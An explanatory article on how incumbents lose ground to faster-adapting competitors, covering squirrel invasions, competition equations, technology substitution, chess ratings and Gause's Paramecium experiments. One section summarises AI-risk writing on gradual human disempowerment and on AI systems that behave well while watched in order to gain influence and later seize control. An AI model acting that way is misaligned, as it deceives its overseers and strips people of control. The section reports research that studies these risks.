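# How incumbents are displaced by faster-adapting competitors without conflict

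## What displacement without conflict means, and why it is studied

A species, a firm, a technology or a group of workers can lose its place to a newcomer without a fight. The red squirrel of Britain is among the best documented examples. Four grey squirrels from North America arrived at Henbury Park in Cheshire in 1876, and landowners released more over the following half-century. Britain now has about 2.7 million greys, according to *Grey Squirrel Density and Damage in Relation to the Presence of Predators*, and the native reds have gone from most habitats that the greys have reached. *Interactions between native and invasive species* (Wauters, Lurz and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research, reports that fieldwork in Italy found few encounters between the two species and no sign that aggression decided the outcome, although biologists had long suspected that the heavier greys drove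 the reds off. Greys eat much the same food as reds and raid the nuts that reds have buried, and fewer young reds join the population where greys are numerous.

An *incumbent*, like the red squirrel in this story, is a species, firm, technology or group of people that holds a position when a competitor arrives. The *entrant*, here the grey squirrel, is that competitor, and it may take over the position. *Displacement without conflict* occurs when the incumbent loses its position because the entrant grows faster, improves faster or attracts more customers, not because the entrant kills, expels or conquers it. A decline alone does not meet the definition. Red squirrels almost died out in Scotland in the 18th century, long before the first grey arrived, and *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* lists woodland destruction, a colder climate and possibly disease as the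 causes.

Ecologists separate *interference competition*, in which one species attacks another or drives it off its ground, from *exploitation competition*, in which one species uses up the food or nest sites before the other can. Many real cases involve both. A mixed case counts as displacement without conflict if the entrant would still have won without the direct harm. Suppose an invading ant both fights resident colonies and finds food faster. The case qualifies if the ant also gains ground where the two species seldom fight, but it is a conquest if the ant advances only where it wins battles.

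The same test applies to disease. Greys carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills reds. Epidemiological modelling cited in *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* suggests that greys replace reds up to 25 times faster when they carry it. But reds have also lost ground to greys in mainland Europe, where the virus is absent. In the part of Piedmont, in northern Italy, that greys colonised, reds disappeared from 62 per cent of the map squares between 1970 and 2010, according to Wauters and colleagues. The British case therefore qualifies as displacement without conflict, although the virus speeds it up. The comparison is imperfect, since *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* notes that in Italy a parasite passes from greys to reds and lowers the reds' survival.

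Lobbying raises a different difficulty because it can ruin a rival without attacking it directly. It falls within the definition, unlike armed seizure of a rival's property, because customers and employers still make the choices even when a new law changes the terms of competition. Lobbying can also make a rival's decline self-reinforcing, since a firm can use its profits to win favourable rules that bring it more profit.

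### Three patterns of decline

In a *smooth decline*, the incumbent's share falls at a pace set by the entrant's steady competitive advantage. In *tipping*, the fall speeds up once the entrant passes some threshold share, because each gain adds to the entrant's advantage, as when each new subscriber makes a telephone network more useful to the next. In a *triggered decline*, an outside shock, such as an epidemic or a recession, starts or speeds up the fall.

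Displacement with and without conflict can be hard to tell apart on a graph. Suppose an incumbent population of 1,000 grows by 2 per cent a year, while an entrant population starts at 10 and grows by 22 per cent. The incumbent's share of the total falls from 99 to 91 per cent over the first thirteen years, then to 49 per cent over the next thirteen. The later fall looks like a collapse, though neither growth rate has changed.

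A different plot removes the illusion. Write E for the entrant's numbers, I for the incumbent's, and s for the gap between their continuous growth rates. Then

ln(E/I) = ln(E₀/I₀) + s·t

where E₀ and I₀ are the starting numbers and t is time. This is a straight line, the *logit line*, and its slope is the entrant's advantage (here about 0.18 a year). A smooth decline keeps to the line. Under tipping the line bends upward as the entrant's share rises, and in regions that the entrant reached at different dates the bend comes at a similar share. A triggered decline breaks at a date: regions at quite different stages break together when the shock arrives. British reds declined slowly from about 1900 and more steeply from the 1920s, a description that fits all three patterns until someone does this work.

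*Analysis of abrupt transitions in ecological systems* (Bestelmeyer, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) sets out a fuller procedure for studying sudden ecological changes in general. It distinguishes slow *drivers*, such as phosphorus running into a lake for decades, from *triggers*, such as a hurricane or a disease outbreak. The researchers plot the driver beside the population, test the population series for breakpoints, check whether its values cluster around two levels instead of one, look for a rise in variance, and compare the link between driver and population before and after the break. They applied this to four American records of 28 to 59 years. Krill off California were following an ocean cycle that had shifted abruptly, so no feedback was needed to explain the jump in krill. Penguins, sea cucumbers and a desert grass showed *hysteresis*, meaning that when conditions reversed, their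 numbers did not return along the same path. Hysteresis suggests that a feedback is holding the new state in place, although long time lags can also produce it. Even in these long records, the breakpoints were significant only at the 10 per cent level, so fifteen annual figures are probably too few to classify a case reliably.

### Share and level, stock and flow

In the arithmetic above, the entrant overtakes the incumbent in about the twenty-sixth year. By then the incumbent's *level*, its absolute number, has grown by two thirds, but its *share*, the fraction of the total it holds, has halved. A census of the incumbent alone would show only the growth and not the fall in share.

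A second pair of measures is stock and flow. *Stock* is the number of horses alive or people employed, and *flow* is the number of foals born or people hired. *Recruitment* is the arrival of new members by birth, hiring or purchase. If a firm whose staff stay for thirty years on average stops hiring, the flow falls to zero at once, but the stock shrinks by only about 3 per cent in the first year. Similarly, figures collected by Wauters and colleagues show that adult red squirrels in conifer plantations survived as well beside grey squirrels as without them, but recruitment of young reds was 13 per cent at the site with greys and 50 per cent at the site without.

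### Why AI researchers ask

Researchers who study risks from AI have taken up the subject because people might lose control of their own societies this way, without a machine uprising. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument at length. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers, whose wages then make them customers, and labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Ideas need human minds to carry them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

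If AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, competition removes the need for human workers. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that relies on human administrators falls behind its rivals. Nobody has to intend this result, and every AI system involved may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent, since they live on oil revenue instead of taxes and answer less to their citizens. The precedent is partial because these states still need human soldiers and clerks. It shows that accountability weakens when a state depends less on its citizens in one way, but not what happens when the state no longer depends on them at all.

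The argument also contains several feedback loops. People stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines even more attractive to employers. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the profit on politics and obtain friendlier rules. Remedies can also backfire, since a state that taxes AI firms to support its citizens gains leverage over people it no longer depends on. The thesis therefore most closely resembles tipping, and it requires no outside shock.

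Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss, the first in share and the second in level. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but make a shrinking fraction of economic and political decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but remain marginal within modern states. Conquest caused that marginalization, so the comparison fits the outcome better than the mechanism. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or supplying human necessities might no longer be profitable.

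The first condition can turn into the second with little warning. In a simplified model the paper plots, the fraction of tasks not yet automated falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last task is automated. Someone who tracked only wages would see good news until late in the period, which is one reason the paper discusses direct measures of human influence.

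### Two accounts that expect a crisis

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. In the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event that destroys or cripples humanity. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms gradually erode society's capacity to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her scenario for the second hypothesis is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have wrecked public debate, and household devices give hackers a way in. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust obstructs the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In this kind of triggered decline, the earlier erosion determines how much damage the trigger does.

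One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as her example. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel fast, but her hypothesis also requires that societies then fail to recover, and the pandemic is poor evidence for that.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, described a slow failure and a sudden one in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the slow one, machine learning is very good at raising profits or lowering reported crime, because trial and error works best for goals that can be measured quickly. It helps much less with what those numbers are meant to measure. As the numbers become worse measures, human reasoning loses its influence over where society is going. People do get richer for a while, and informed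 observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because over the short term the process resembles familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. There may be no moment when people broadly agree that the failure has happened.

The sudden part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training could produce them unintentionally, because scoring well in training helps a system gain influence. Such systems behave well as long as doing so earns them more responsibility. That incentive disappears once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many simultaneous failures. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, though he also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order and no person or machine carries it out. Displacement without conflict includes the years of growing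 dependence that make a seizure of control possible, but not the seizure itself.

Christiano now expects events to move faster. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in Toronto in November 2026 he spoke of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The 2019 essay already noted that very fast progress would leave less room for the slow part.

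In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that the gradual scenarios would stay peaceful. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both include feedbacks that worsen the risk but omit those that would limit it, especially organised resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, so they are better evidence that displacement provokes conflict than that conflict reverses it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect automated surveillance and policing to make it less effective.

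History can narrow some of these disagreements by showing how often incumbents declined at a steady pace, how often their decline became self-reinforcing, and whether shocks changed the outcome or only its timing. It cannot show whether AI will outcompete people at nearly all work, because no earlier entrant has done so. Looms and calculators took over particular tasks and left the others to people. History also cannot test claims about influence-seeking systems, because earlier technologies such as tractors did not behave well in order to win people's trust. All three accounts allow a long period in which human influence declines without a breakdown, so the absence of one so far would not favour any of them.

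### The cases that people remember

Any collection of past displacements is likely to over-represent contests that the incumbent lost. Grey squirrels released in Melbourne, Ballarat and Adelaide died out, but these failures are rarely discussed. Many small releases in Britain may have left no record, and Wauters and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about the fate of many introductions. Defeats can also be provisional. A history of Ireland's squirrels that ended in 2000 would have recorded only a defeat for the reds, but between 2007 and 2019 the greys' range shrank by 41 per cent and the reds' range grew by 51 per cent, as the pine marten, a native predator, spread again. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, found that recovering martens suppressed greys and helped reds in Britain too.

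A sample of incumbents that lost can show how incumbents lose, but not how often, and it makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose a certain sign came before 18 of 20 remembered defeats. If the same sign also appeared in 180 contests that the incumbent survived, an incumbent that shows it has a one in eleven chance of losing. Calculating the real figure requires records of incumbents that faced a similar entrant and survived, and those are scarce because a challenger that fails early seldom leaves much of a record.

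## Mathematical models of takeover

The simplest arithmetic of displacement gives each population a fixed growth rate, as if neither took anything from the other. Real competitors share food, land or customers, and their growth slows as these run short. Ecologists usually describe such a contest with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka in the United States and Vito Volterra in Italy published independently in the 1920s. With I for the incumbent's numbers and E for the entrant's, the equations are

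dI/dt = r₁·I·(1 − (I + α·E)/K₁)

dE/dt = r₂·E·(1 − (E + β·I)/K₂)

Each r is the rate at which a population grows when it is small and has no competitors. Each K is a *carrying capacity*, the size at which that population would stop growing if it lived alone. The constants α and β measure competition. If α = 0.5, two entrants take as much from the incumbents as one extra incumbent would. β measures the effect of incumbents on entrants in the same way.

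### When the entrant excludes the incumbent

*Interacting populations 1*, a textbook chapter on red and grey squirrels, explains that no formula gives I and E at every date, but two tests show how the contest ends. In the first, a few entrants arrive where the incumbent has already reached its carrying capacity. Setting I = K₁ and E close to zero in the second equation gives the entrants a growth rate per head of r₂(1 − β·K₁/K₂), which is positive if K₂ > β·K₁. Biologists call this initial growth rate the entrant's *invasion fitness*. In the second test, a few surviving incumbents among K₂ entrants will recover if K₁ > α·K₂.

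The entrant excludes the incumbent if it can invade and the incumbent cannot recover from small numbers. Both persist if each can grow from small numbers in the other's presence. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) states this condition in a form equivalent to 1/β > K₁/K₂ > α. The table applies the two tests to an incumbent with a carrying capacity of 1,000.

| Entrant's carrying capacity | α and β | Can entrants invade? | Can incumbents recover? | Outcome |
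|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | both 1 | Yes | No | Entrant replaces incumbent |
| 1,200 | both 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 533 incumbents and 933 entrants persist |
| 1,200 | both 1.5 | No | No | The starting numbers decide |
| 900 | both 1 | No | Yes | Entrant dies out |

An entrant with the same 20 per cent edge in carrying capacity can therefore displace the incumbent, coexist with it or fail to invade, depending on how strongly the two compete. Multiplying the two conditions for coexistence shows that αβ must be less than 1. In practice, each population has to limit its own growth more than its rival's, for instance because the two eat partly different food. If α and β both equal 1 and the carrying capacities are equal, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) derives this line of equilibria when each competitor has zero invasion fitness against the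 other, and chance then decides the outcome.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ appear in neither test. They set the speed of the contest and can affect the outcome when it depends on starting numbers. But a takeover requires the entrant to grow where the incumbent is already abundant, and an entrant that multiplies quickly in an empty environment may be unable to do this. In a laboratory example, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* that one of two competing microbes multiplied faster while the other better withstood accumulated waste.

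The tests can also be applied to an entrant that improves gradually. Suppose its carrying capacity rises by 2 per cent a year while the incumbent's stays at 1,000. With α and β at 0.5, the entrant can get in once its capacity passes 500, but it cannot drive the incumbent out until its capacity passes 2,000, about 69 years later. With α and β at 0.95, the thresholds are 950 and 1,053, only about five years apart. The takeover itself lags behind these dates because populations need time to adjust. Still, an incumbent can coexist with the entrant for decades if the two do different things, but only briefly if they do nearly the same thing.

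### The logit line

The equations become much simpler when they describe the entrant's share of the total, f = E/(E + I), instead of the two populations. Since f/(1 − f) equals E/I, the logarithm of that ratio changes at the rate s, the gap between the two growth rates. Then

df/dt = s·f·(1 − f)

If s is constant, dividing both sides by f(1 − f) and integrating gives

ln(f/(1 − f)) = s·(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date at which the entrant holds half. This is the logit line again, now written in terms of share. A hard winter or a boom that changes both growth rates by the same amount does not move it, because only the gap matters.

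Two competitors with identical needs come close to this ideal. In the table's example, α and β are both 1 and the entrant replaces the incumbent. If both populations have r = 1.1 a year, the entrant's advantage rises only from 0.18 a year at the start to 0.22 at the end, so the line is nearly straight. Mercure (2012), in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, also connects the two models, arguing that logistic curves describe the replacement of technologies well but that the Lotka–Volterra family is more rigorous.

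Population geneticists use the same equation for a gene variant spreading through an asexual population, with s as the strength of selection. In *The growth of mixed populations*, Lotka acknowledged that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had reached a similar conclusion in 1924 for two competing inherited types. Fisher and Pry brought the line into the study of technology in *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971) and found that it fitted a wide variety of substitutions.

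If an entrant's advantage s is 0.2 a year, it takes about 12 years to go from a 1 to a 10 per cent share, 22 years to go from 10 to 90, and 12 more to reach 99. Fisher and Pry called the time from 10 to 90 per cent the *takeover time*. It equals ln(81)/s, or about 4.4/s. Their estimates of 58 years for synthetic rubber and 10.5 years for a new steelmaking furnace therefore correspond to advantages of about 0.08 and 0.42 a year.

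Several quite different processes produce this line. One model treats an innovation like an infection. It assumes that the number of potential users is fixed, every pair meets equally often, each meeting between a user and a non-user has the same chance of passing the innovation on, and nobody who adopts it gives it up (Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka, 1996, *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*).

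Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, started from investment instead. He assumed that an established technology pays for its own expansion. If a product sells at price p and costs c to make, and the capacity to make one more unit a year costs k, then output grows at the rate (p − c)/k. Subtracting the old technology's growth rate from the new one's removes the price, so with equal capacity costs

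s = (c_old − c_new)/k

A technology that makes each unit 10 pence more cheaply, with capacity at 50 pence a unit, has an advantage of 0.2 a year.

Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, asked why investors keep building the inferior technology. If they always chose the best option, all new construction would switch to it at once. He argued that they weigh expected returns against confidence, which grows with the number of plants already running. He also noted that some favourable technologies remained "unfashionable" until the industry they belonged to declined.

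These explanations all predict a straight line, but they differ on what would happen in a slump. Spinrad's market models imply that substitution stops when an industry stops growing, which he found implausible. In Peterka's model, a technology with low running costs spreads very rapidly when growth stops. A straight line in past data is therefore good evidence of a stable gap in growth rates but poor evidence of its cause, which is needed to predict how a recession will affect the incumbent.

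A line fitted to early data can also miss a limit on the entrant's share. The incumbent may have a *refuge*, a place, task or market segment where the entrant has no advantage. One variant of the model, which Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka attribute to Blackman, replaces 1 − f with F − f, where F is the highest share the entrant can reach. If the entrant's initial advantage is 0.2 a year and F is 60 per cent, its share climbs from 1 to 10 per cent in 12.3 years, compared with 12.0 years without a ceiling. That difference is too small to detect in ordinary market statistics, yet the incumbent keeps two fifths of the market if there is a ceiling and loses nearly all of it if there isn't.

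When three technologies compete, the middle one may displace the oldest while the newest displaces it. Its share then rises and later falls, and so does its logit plot. The logarithm of the ratio between any two of the three shares still follows a straight line if their advantages are steady, and Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka use this to estimate advantages.

### Why the incumbent's numbers keep rising

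Suppose now that the total, N, grows at a steady rate g. The incumbent's level is (1 − f)·N. On the logit line, the factor 1 − f shrinks at the rate s·f, so the incumbent's level grows at the rate

g − s·f

The incumbent keeps growing in absolute terms until the entrant's share reaches g/s, where g is the growth rate of the total and s is the entrant's growth advantage. If the total grows by 3 per cent a year and the entrant's advantage is 15 per cent, the incumbent's level peaks when the entrant holds 20 per cent.

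If the entrant starts with 1 per cent of the population, the incumbent's numbers grow every year for about 21 years, to 54 per cent above their starting level. About 13 years later they have fallen back to that level, and the entrant holds 65 per cent of the population. If the total population's growth rate, g, is larger than the entrant's growth-rate advantage, s, the incumbent's numbers never fall, however small its share becomes.

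The formula assumes that the entrant does not affect g, the growth rate of the total. But an entrant that brings in new customers, perhaps by charging less, raises g as it spreads, which postpones or prevents the incumbent's peak. If the total has stopped growing because food or demand has run out, g is zero and the incumbent starts to shrink as soon as the entrant has an advantage.

Displacement shows up even later in stocks than in flows. If the same figures describe hiring, with f as the entrant's share of new places, hiring of incumbents peaks in year 21. If 5 per cent of the incumbent workforce leaves each year, that workforce keeps growing for about ten more years, because new arrivals still outnumber departures. By the time it peaks, the entrant takes about half of all new places.

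### An entrant that improves faster

A constant s describes an entrant that is better by a fixed margin. An entrant that adapts faster has a margin that widens, and the simplest way to write this is

s(t) = s₀ + a·t

where s₀ is the advantage at the start and a is the yearly increase in it. Integrating gives

ln(f/(1 − f)) = ln(f₀/(1 − f₀)) + s₀·t + a·t²/2

so the logit plot becomes a parabola. The constant a measures the gap between two rates of improvement. An incumbent that improves as fast as its rival keeps a at zero, even if both improve rapidly.

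Suppose an entrant starts with a 1 per cent share and a disadvantage of 0.05 a year (s₀ = −0.05), and its position improves by 0.01 each year. Its share falls to 0.88 per cent over the first five years, returns to 1 per cent in year 10 and reaches 2.7 per cent in year 20. It passes 10 per cent in year 27, 50 per cent in about year 36 and 90 per cent in year 42.

A forecaster in year 15 would see an entrant with about 1.5 per cent of the market and a current advantage of 0.1 a year. Extending that slope as a straight logit line puts the halfway point in year 57, which is 21 years too late. The forecaster can use the timing of past stages to check whether a straight line fits. On any straight logit line, the climb from 1 to 10 per cent takes a little over half as long as the climb from 10 to 90. In this example, the first climb takes almost twice as long as the second, or about a fifth longer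 if the forecaster leaves out the first ten years, when the entrant made no net progress.

Both economic accounts allow the advantage to change. Spinrad notes that all the parameters of his and Peterka's models can vary with time. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka regard a constant advantage as a good approximation only over fairly short periods, because research repeatedly changed the ranking of the steelmaking methods they studied.

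When an entrant's advantage grows over time, the incumbent's decline doesn't exactly fit the smooth, tipping or triggered pattern. The line bends upward, as in tipping, but the bend depends on the date rather than the entrant's share. Comparing two regions that the entrant reached twenty years apart can help distinguish a growing advantage from tipping. If the advantage grows because the entrant is improving everywhere, both lines have the same slope in any given year, even though the shares differ. If the advantage grows because of the entrant's own success, the slopes match when the shares match. A single national series usually cannot separate the two explanations, because time and share rise together.

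The example also leaves out the risk of early extinction. While the entrant's advantage s is negative, so is its invasion fitness, and in a real, finite population it may disappear before it improves. It needs a subsidy, a patient owner or a refuge of its own to survive until s turns positive.

### Tipping, and what one shock can do

In tipping, the entrant's advantage depends on its own share. A simple version is

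df/dt = f·(1 − f)·(b·f − c)

Here c is the entrant's disadvantage when almost nobody uses it, and b measures how much each gain in share helps it. The entrant's advantage, b·f − c, is negative below the threshold share f = c/b and positive above it. If b is 0.4 and c is 0.08, the threshold is 20 per cent. An entrant with a 15 per cent share loses share slowly at first and then faster, while one with 25 per cent grows until it has the whole market.

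Lotka and Volterra's equations can produce the same behaviour. When α and β are both 1.5, as in the table's example, neither incumbents nor entrants can grow from small numbers in a place already full of the other. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population* (2019) maps this region of strong mutual competition, in which either population is stable alone. With the table's figures, the two populations balance at 640 incumbents and 240 entrants, but a small shift from that point towards either population keeps growing.

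An epidemic that kills half the incumbents and no entrants raises an entrant's share from 15 per cent to 26 per cent. If the threshold above which the entrant gains is 20 per cent, its share keeps growing after the epidemic ends. It takes about 18 years to reach 50 per cent and only 11 more to reach 90 per cent. An epidemic that killed a fifth of the incumbents would have raised the share to 18 per cent, and it would then have fallen again. To bring the entrant up to the threshold, the epidemic must kill about 29 per cent of the incumbents.

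The same epidemic has a much smaller effect when the incumbents are declining smoothly. Halving their number doubles E/I, which raises the logit line by ln 2, or 0.69, without changing its slope. With s = 0.2 a year, the entrant then reaches each later share three and a half years sooner. A single shock therefore changes the date of the outcome when the advantage is steady, but can change the outcome when the entrant is near a threshold. A lasting change, such as a permanent tax on the incumbent, alters the slope in either case.

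The entrant's share before the shock matters as much as the size of the shock. If the entrant held 5 per cent when half the incumbents died, its share would rise to 9.5 per cent and then fall again. If the entrant took over one region while the incumbents recovered in another after the same epidemic, observers might look for a local difference in the epidemic, even though the regions had differed only in how far the entrant had already spread.

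A threshold can also fall gradually, without a shock. If steady improvement halves the handicap c, the threshold in this example drops from 20 to 10 per cent, and an entrant holding 15 per cent starts to gain share once the threshold falls below that level. No sudden event causes the turn, so anyone who looks for one will either find nothing or mistake a coincidence for the cause.

### Steady progress past a fixed standard

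Rapid reversals can occur without feedback when an entrant improves at a steady pace and the incumbent's performance hardly changes. Andy Jones's essay *Horses* (2025) illustrates this with computer chess and the disappearance of American horses. Jones, an early researcher at the AI company Anthropic, writes that chess programs improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. By his account, a human grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000, and the same grandmaster would lose 90 per cent ten years later.

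*Elo* is the standard rating system for chess players. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as one and a draw as half. Taking logarithms gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = D·ln(10)/400

If the computer's rating rises steadily, the logit of its expected score therefore also rises in a straight line, as the logit of market share does. At 50 points a year, the slope is 0.29 a year.

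An expected score of 90 per cent requires a lead of 382 points. For a human's score to fall from 90 to 10 per cent, the computer has to gain 763 points, going from 382 behind to 382 ahead. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years. Jones's figure of ten years would require a gain of 76 points a year.

*Historic trends in chess AI*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, found that the ratings of the best programs on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The exception was a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress, which came partly from new testing hardware. The best program was rated 2607 at the end of 2000 and 3227 at the end of 2010. To score 90 per cent against the program of 2000, a player would have needed a rating of 2989, which no human has ever reached. In July 2000, the program Deep Junior scored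 four and a half points in nine games against grandmasters at a tournament in Dortmund, an even result.

On the same list, a grandmaster rated 2700 could expect to score 90 per cent against the best program of about 1996 and less than 10 per cent against the best programs from 2008 onwards. The reversal thus took about 12 years, a period shortened by the jump, and began earlier than Jones says. The comparison is approximate because the association matched its scale to human ratings in 2000 and afterwards based its ratings on games between programs. The correction does not change the main claim that programs improved fairly steadily for decades, while a given grandmaster went from nearly always winning to nearly always losing in a small part of that time.

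The human standard rose only slightly during this period. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* lists the highest human rating as 2785 in 1972, 2851 in 1999 and 2882 in 2014. The gain was about 2 points a year, and computers may have contributed to it by improving how people train.

The change was much slower for chess players as a whole than for any one player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner's strength in 1957 to a rating above every human's in 2006, although the early figure comes from a graph that cites no sources. Beginners lost their lead decades before champions did, so how sudden a takeover looks depends on how much the incumbents differ from one another.

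Buyers show the same effect. Suppose a machine costs £100, its price falls by 10 per cent a year, and each buyer switches to it when the price drops below their own limit. If most buyers' limits lie between £50 and £100, most switch within about seven years. If the limits are spread between £20 and £100, it takes about fifteen years. The price falls at the same rate in both cases, and no buyer influences another.

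Chess also shows that competitors can be outperformed without being displaced. People still play one another and follow human championships because they want a contest between people. An expected score, which predicts the result of a game, can forecast market share only where customers care about nothing but the result.

### What the equations leave out

These equations all describe averages in large, well-mixed populations, but chance matters more when the entrant is rare. Suppose each individual of a new type leaves 1.01 offspring on average, with the usual random variation, while the incumbents only replace themselves. A lone newcomer then has about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, and even ten newcomers have less than one chance in five. Most entrants with such a small advantage would die out, and the logit line describes only the few that survive.

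Chance can also affect the outcome long after a competitor arrives. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022), simulated foragers competed in runs that differed only in their random numbers. Some runs ended in exclusion within one season, while in others the competitors coexisted for more than a million generations. According to the same paper, two competitors may also coexist if the seasons change about as fast as one would exclude the other, because neither has enough time to eliminate its rival. Models with constant coefficients do not account for this effect of changing seasons.

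The advantage s is hard to know in advance. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka think it could in principle be calculated from a technology's price and technical qualities, but they consider this difficult in practice and recommend estimating it from past shares. Early in a takeover, when a warning would be most useful, the record of past shares is shortest. For an entrant at 1 per cent, an estimate of s between 0.15 and 0.25 a year puts the halfway point 18 to 31 years away. This method cannot estimate s for an entrant that has not yet appeared, and Peterka writes that the model in his report "cannot forecast the birth of a new technology".

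The equations also assume that competitors' behaviour stays fixed. An incumbent firm that is losing share may cut prices, copy the entrant or lobby for protection, and each response changes s during the forecast period. The equations also cannot distinguish displacement without conflict from conquest, because the coefficient α measures only how much each entrant harms the incumbents, and eating their food can give the same value as killing them. Researchers have to observe how the incumbents disappear to tell the two apart, as they did when they recorded how rarely red and grey squirrels met in Italian woods.

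## Laboratory contests between competing organisms

In a laboratory, a researcher can hold food and climate steady, watch how the losing population disappears, and repeat the contest to see whether it ends the same way. Georgii Gause, a biologist at the University of Moscow, ran such experiments in the early 1930s to test the equations of Lotka and Volterra. His best-known subjects were two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that swim and eat bacteria.

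### Two species in one tube

In an experiment reported in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 *P. caudatum* into a tube holding five cubic centimetres of salt solution at 26°C. Each day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of its contents, counted the animals in it and threw it away. He then spun the tube until the remaining animals sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in fresh solution with a measured dose of bacteria. The bacteria could not multiply in the solution, so food arrived at a fixed rate.

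Both species multiplied for the first five to eight days, and *P. caudatum* at first grew slightly better than it did alone. Once the animals were eating all the food that arrived, their total could no longer grow, and each species had to replace the tenth of its population that Gause removed every day. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it replaced its own losses and also filled some of the room left by the *P. caudatum* he removed. Neither species attacked the other, and *P. caudatum* declined because it reproduced too slowly to replace its losses.

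The appendix to *The Struggle for Existence* gives the average number of animals in each half-centimetre sample:

| Tubes | Day 8 | Day 16 | Day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original salt solution | 221 *aurelia*, 124 *caudatum* | 363 and 55 | 350 and 20 |
| Improved solution, full ration | 240 and 40 | 294 and 9 | no count |
| Improved solution, half ration | 162 and 21 | 220 and 0 | no count |

*P. caudatum* had vanished from the half-ration samples by day 16. In the other tubes it was rare but still present when the counts ended. Gause's conclusion that one species always displaced the other completely therefore rests partly on extrapolation. The decline looks smooth. In the original solution, the logarithm of the ratio of *P. aurelia* to *P. caudatum* rose by 0.16 a day from day 8 to day 16 and by 0.11 a day after that. Under tipping, the logarithm would have risen faster as *P. aurelia*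 gained share.

The equations correctly predicted which species would win, but not how fast. Alone on half rations, *P. aurelia* had a maximum growth rate of 1.12 a day and *P. caudatum* 0.79. In a full tube both grow far more slowly, because they only replace what Gause removes. On these figures, the ratio of *P. aurelia* to *P. caudatum* should rise by about a quarter in a week. In the half-ration tubes it rose from about 8 on day 8 to 74 on day 15, although the last figure depends on a count of only three *P. caudatum*. Gause used the equations only to work out which species would die out, and left the rate to later research. Similarly, Crombie's (1945) equations for insects that infest stored grain always predicted the outcome but sometimes fitted the counts poorly.

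The advantage also depended on whether the tube contained the bacterium that Gause supplied as food, which gives off waste that slows *P. caudatum*. In the experiment by Gause and colleagues mentioned earlier, which did not use that bacterium, *P. caudatum* bred faster and *P. aurelia* withstood waste better.

Gause later paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and the two survived together. Macmillan's textbook account, *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, gives his explanation that *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* competed for bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast. Diet may not be the whole reason, because *P. bursaria* also carries green algae inside its cell that can supply it with sugars. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes a later experiment in which *P. bursaria* competed for bacteria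 with other single-celled species. Its algae gave it a private source of food that let it coexist with them, but when the researchers removed the algae, one species excluded the other.

Gause introduced both species at once and in equal numbers, so neither was an incumbent. His experiments show what happens when two similar species share one food supply, but not whether a few newcomers could establish themselves in a tube the other species had already filled.

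### Flour beetles and chance

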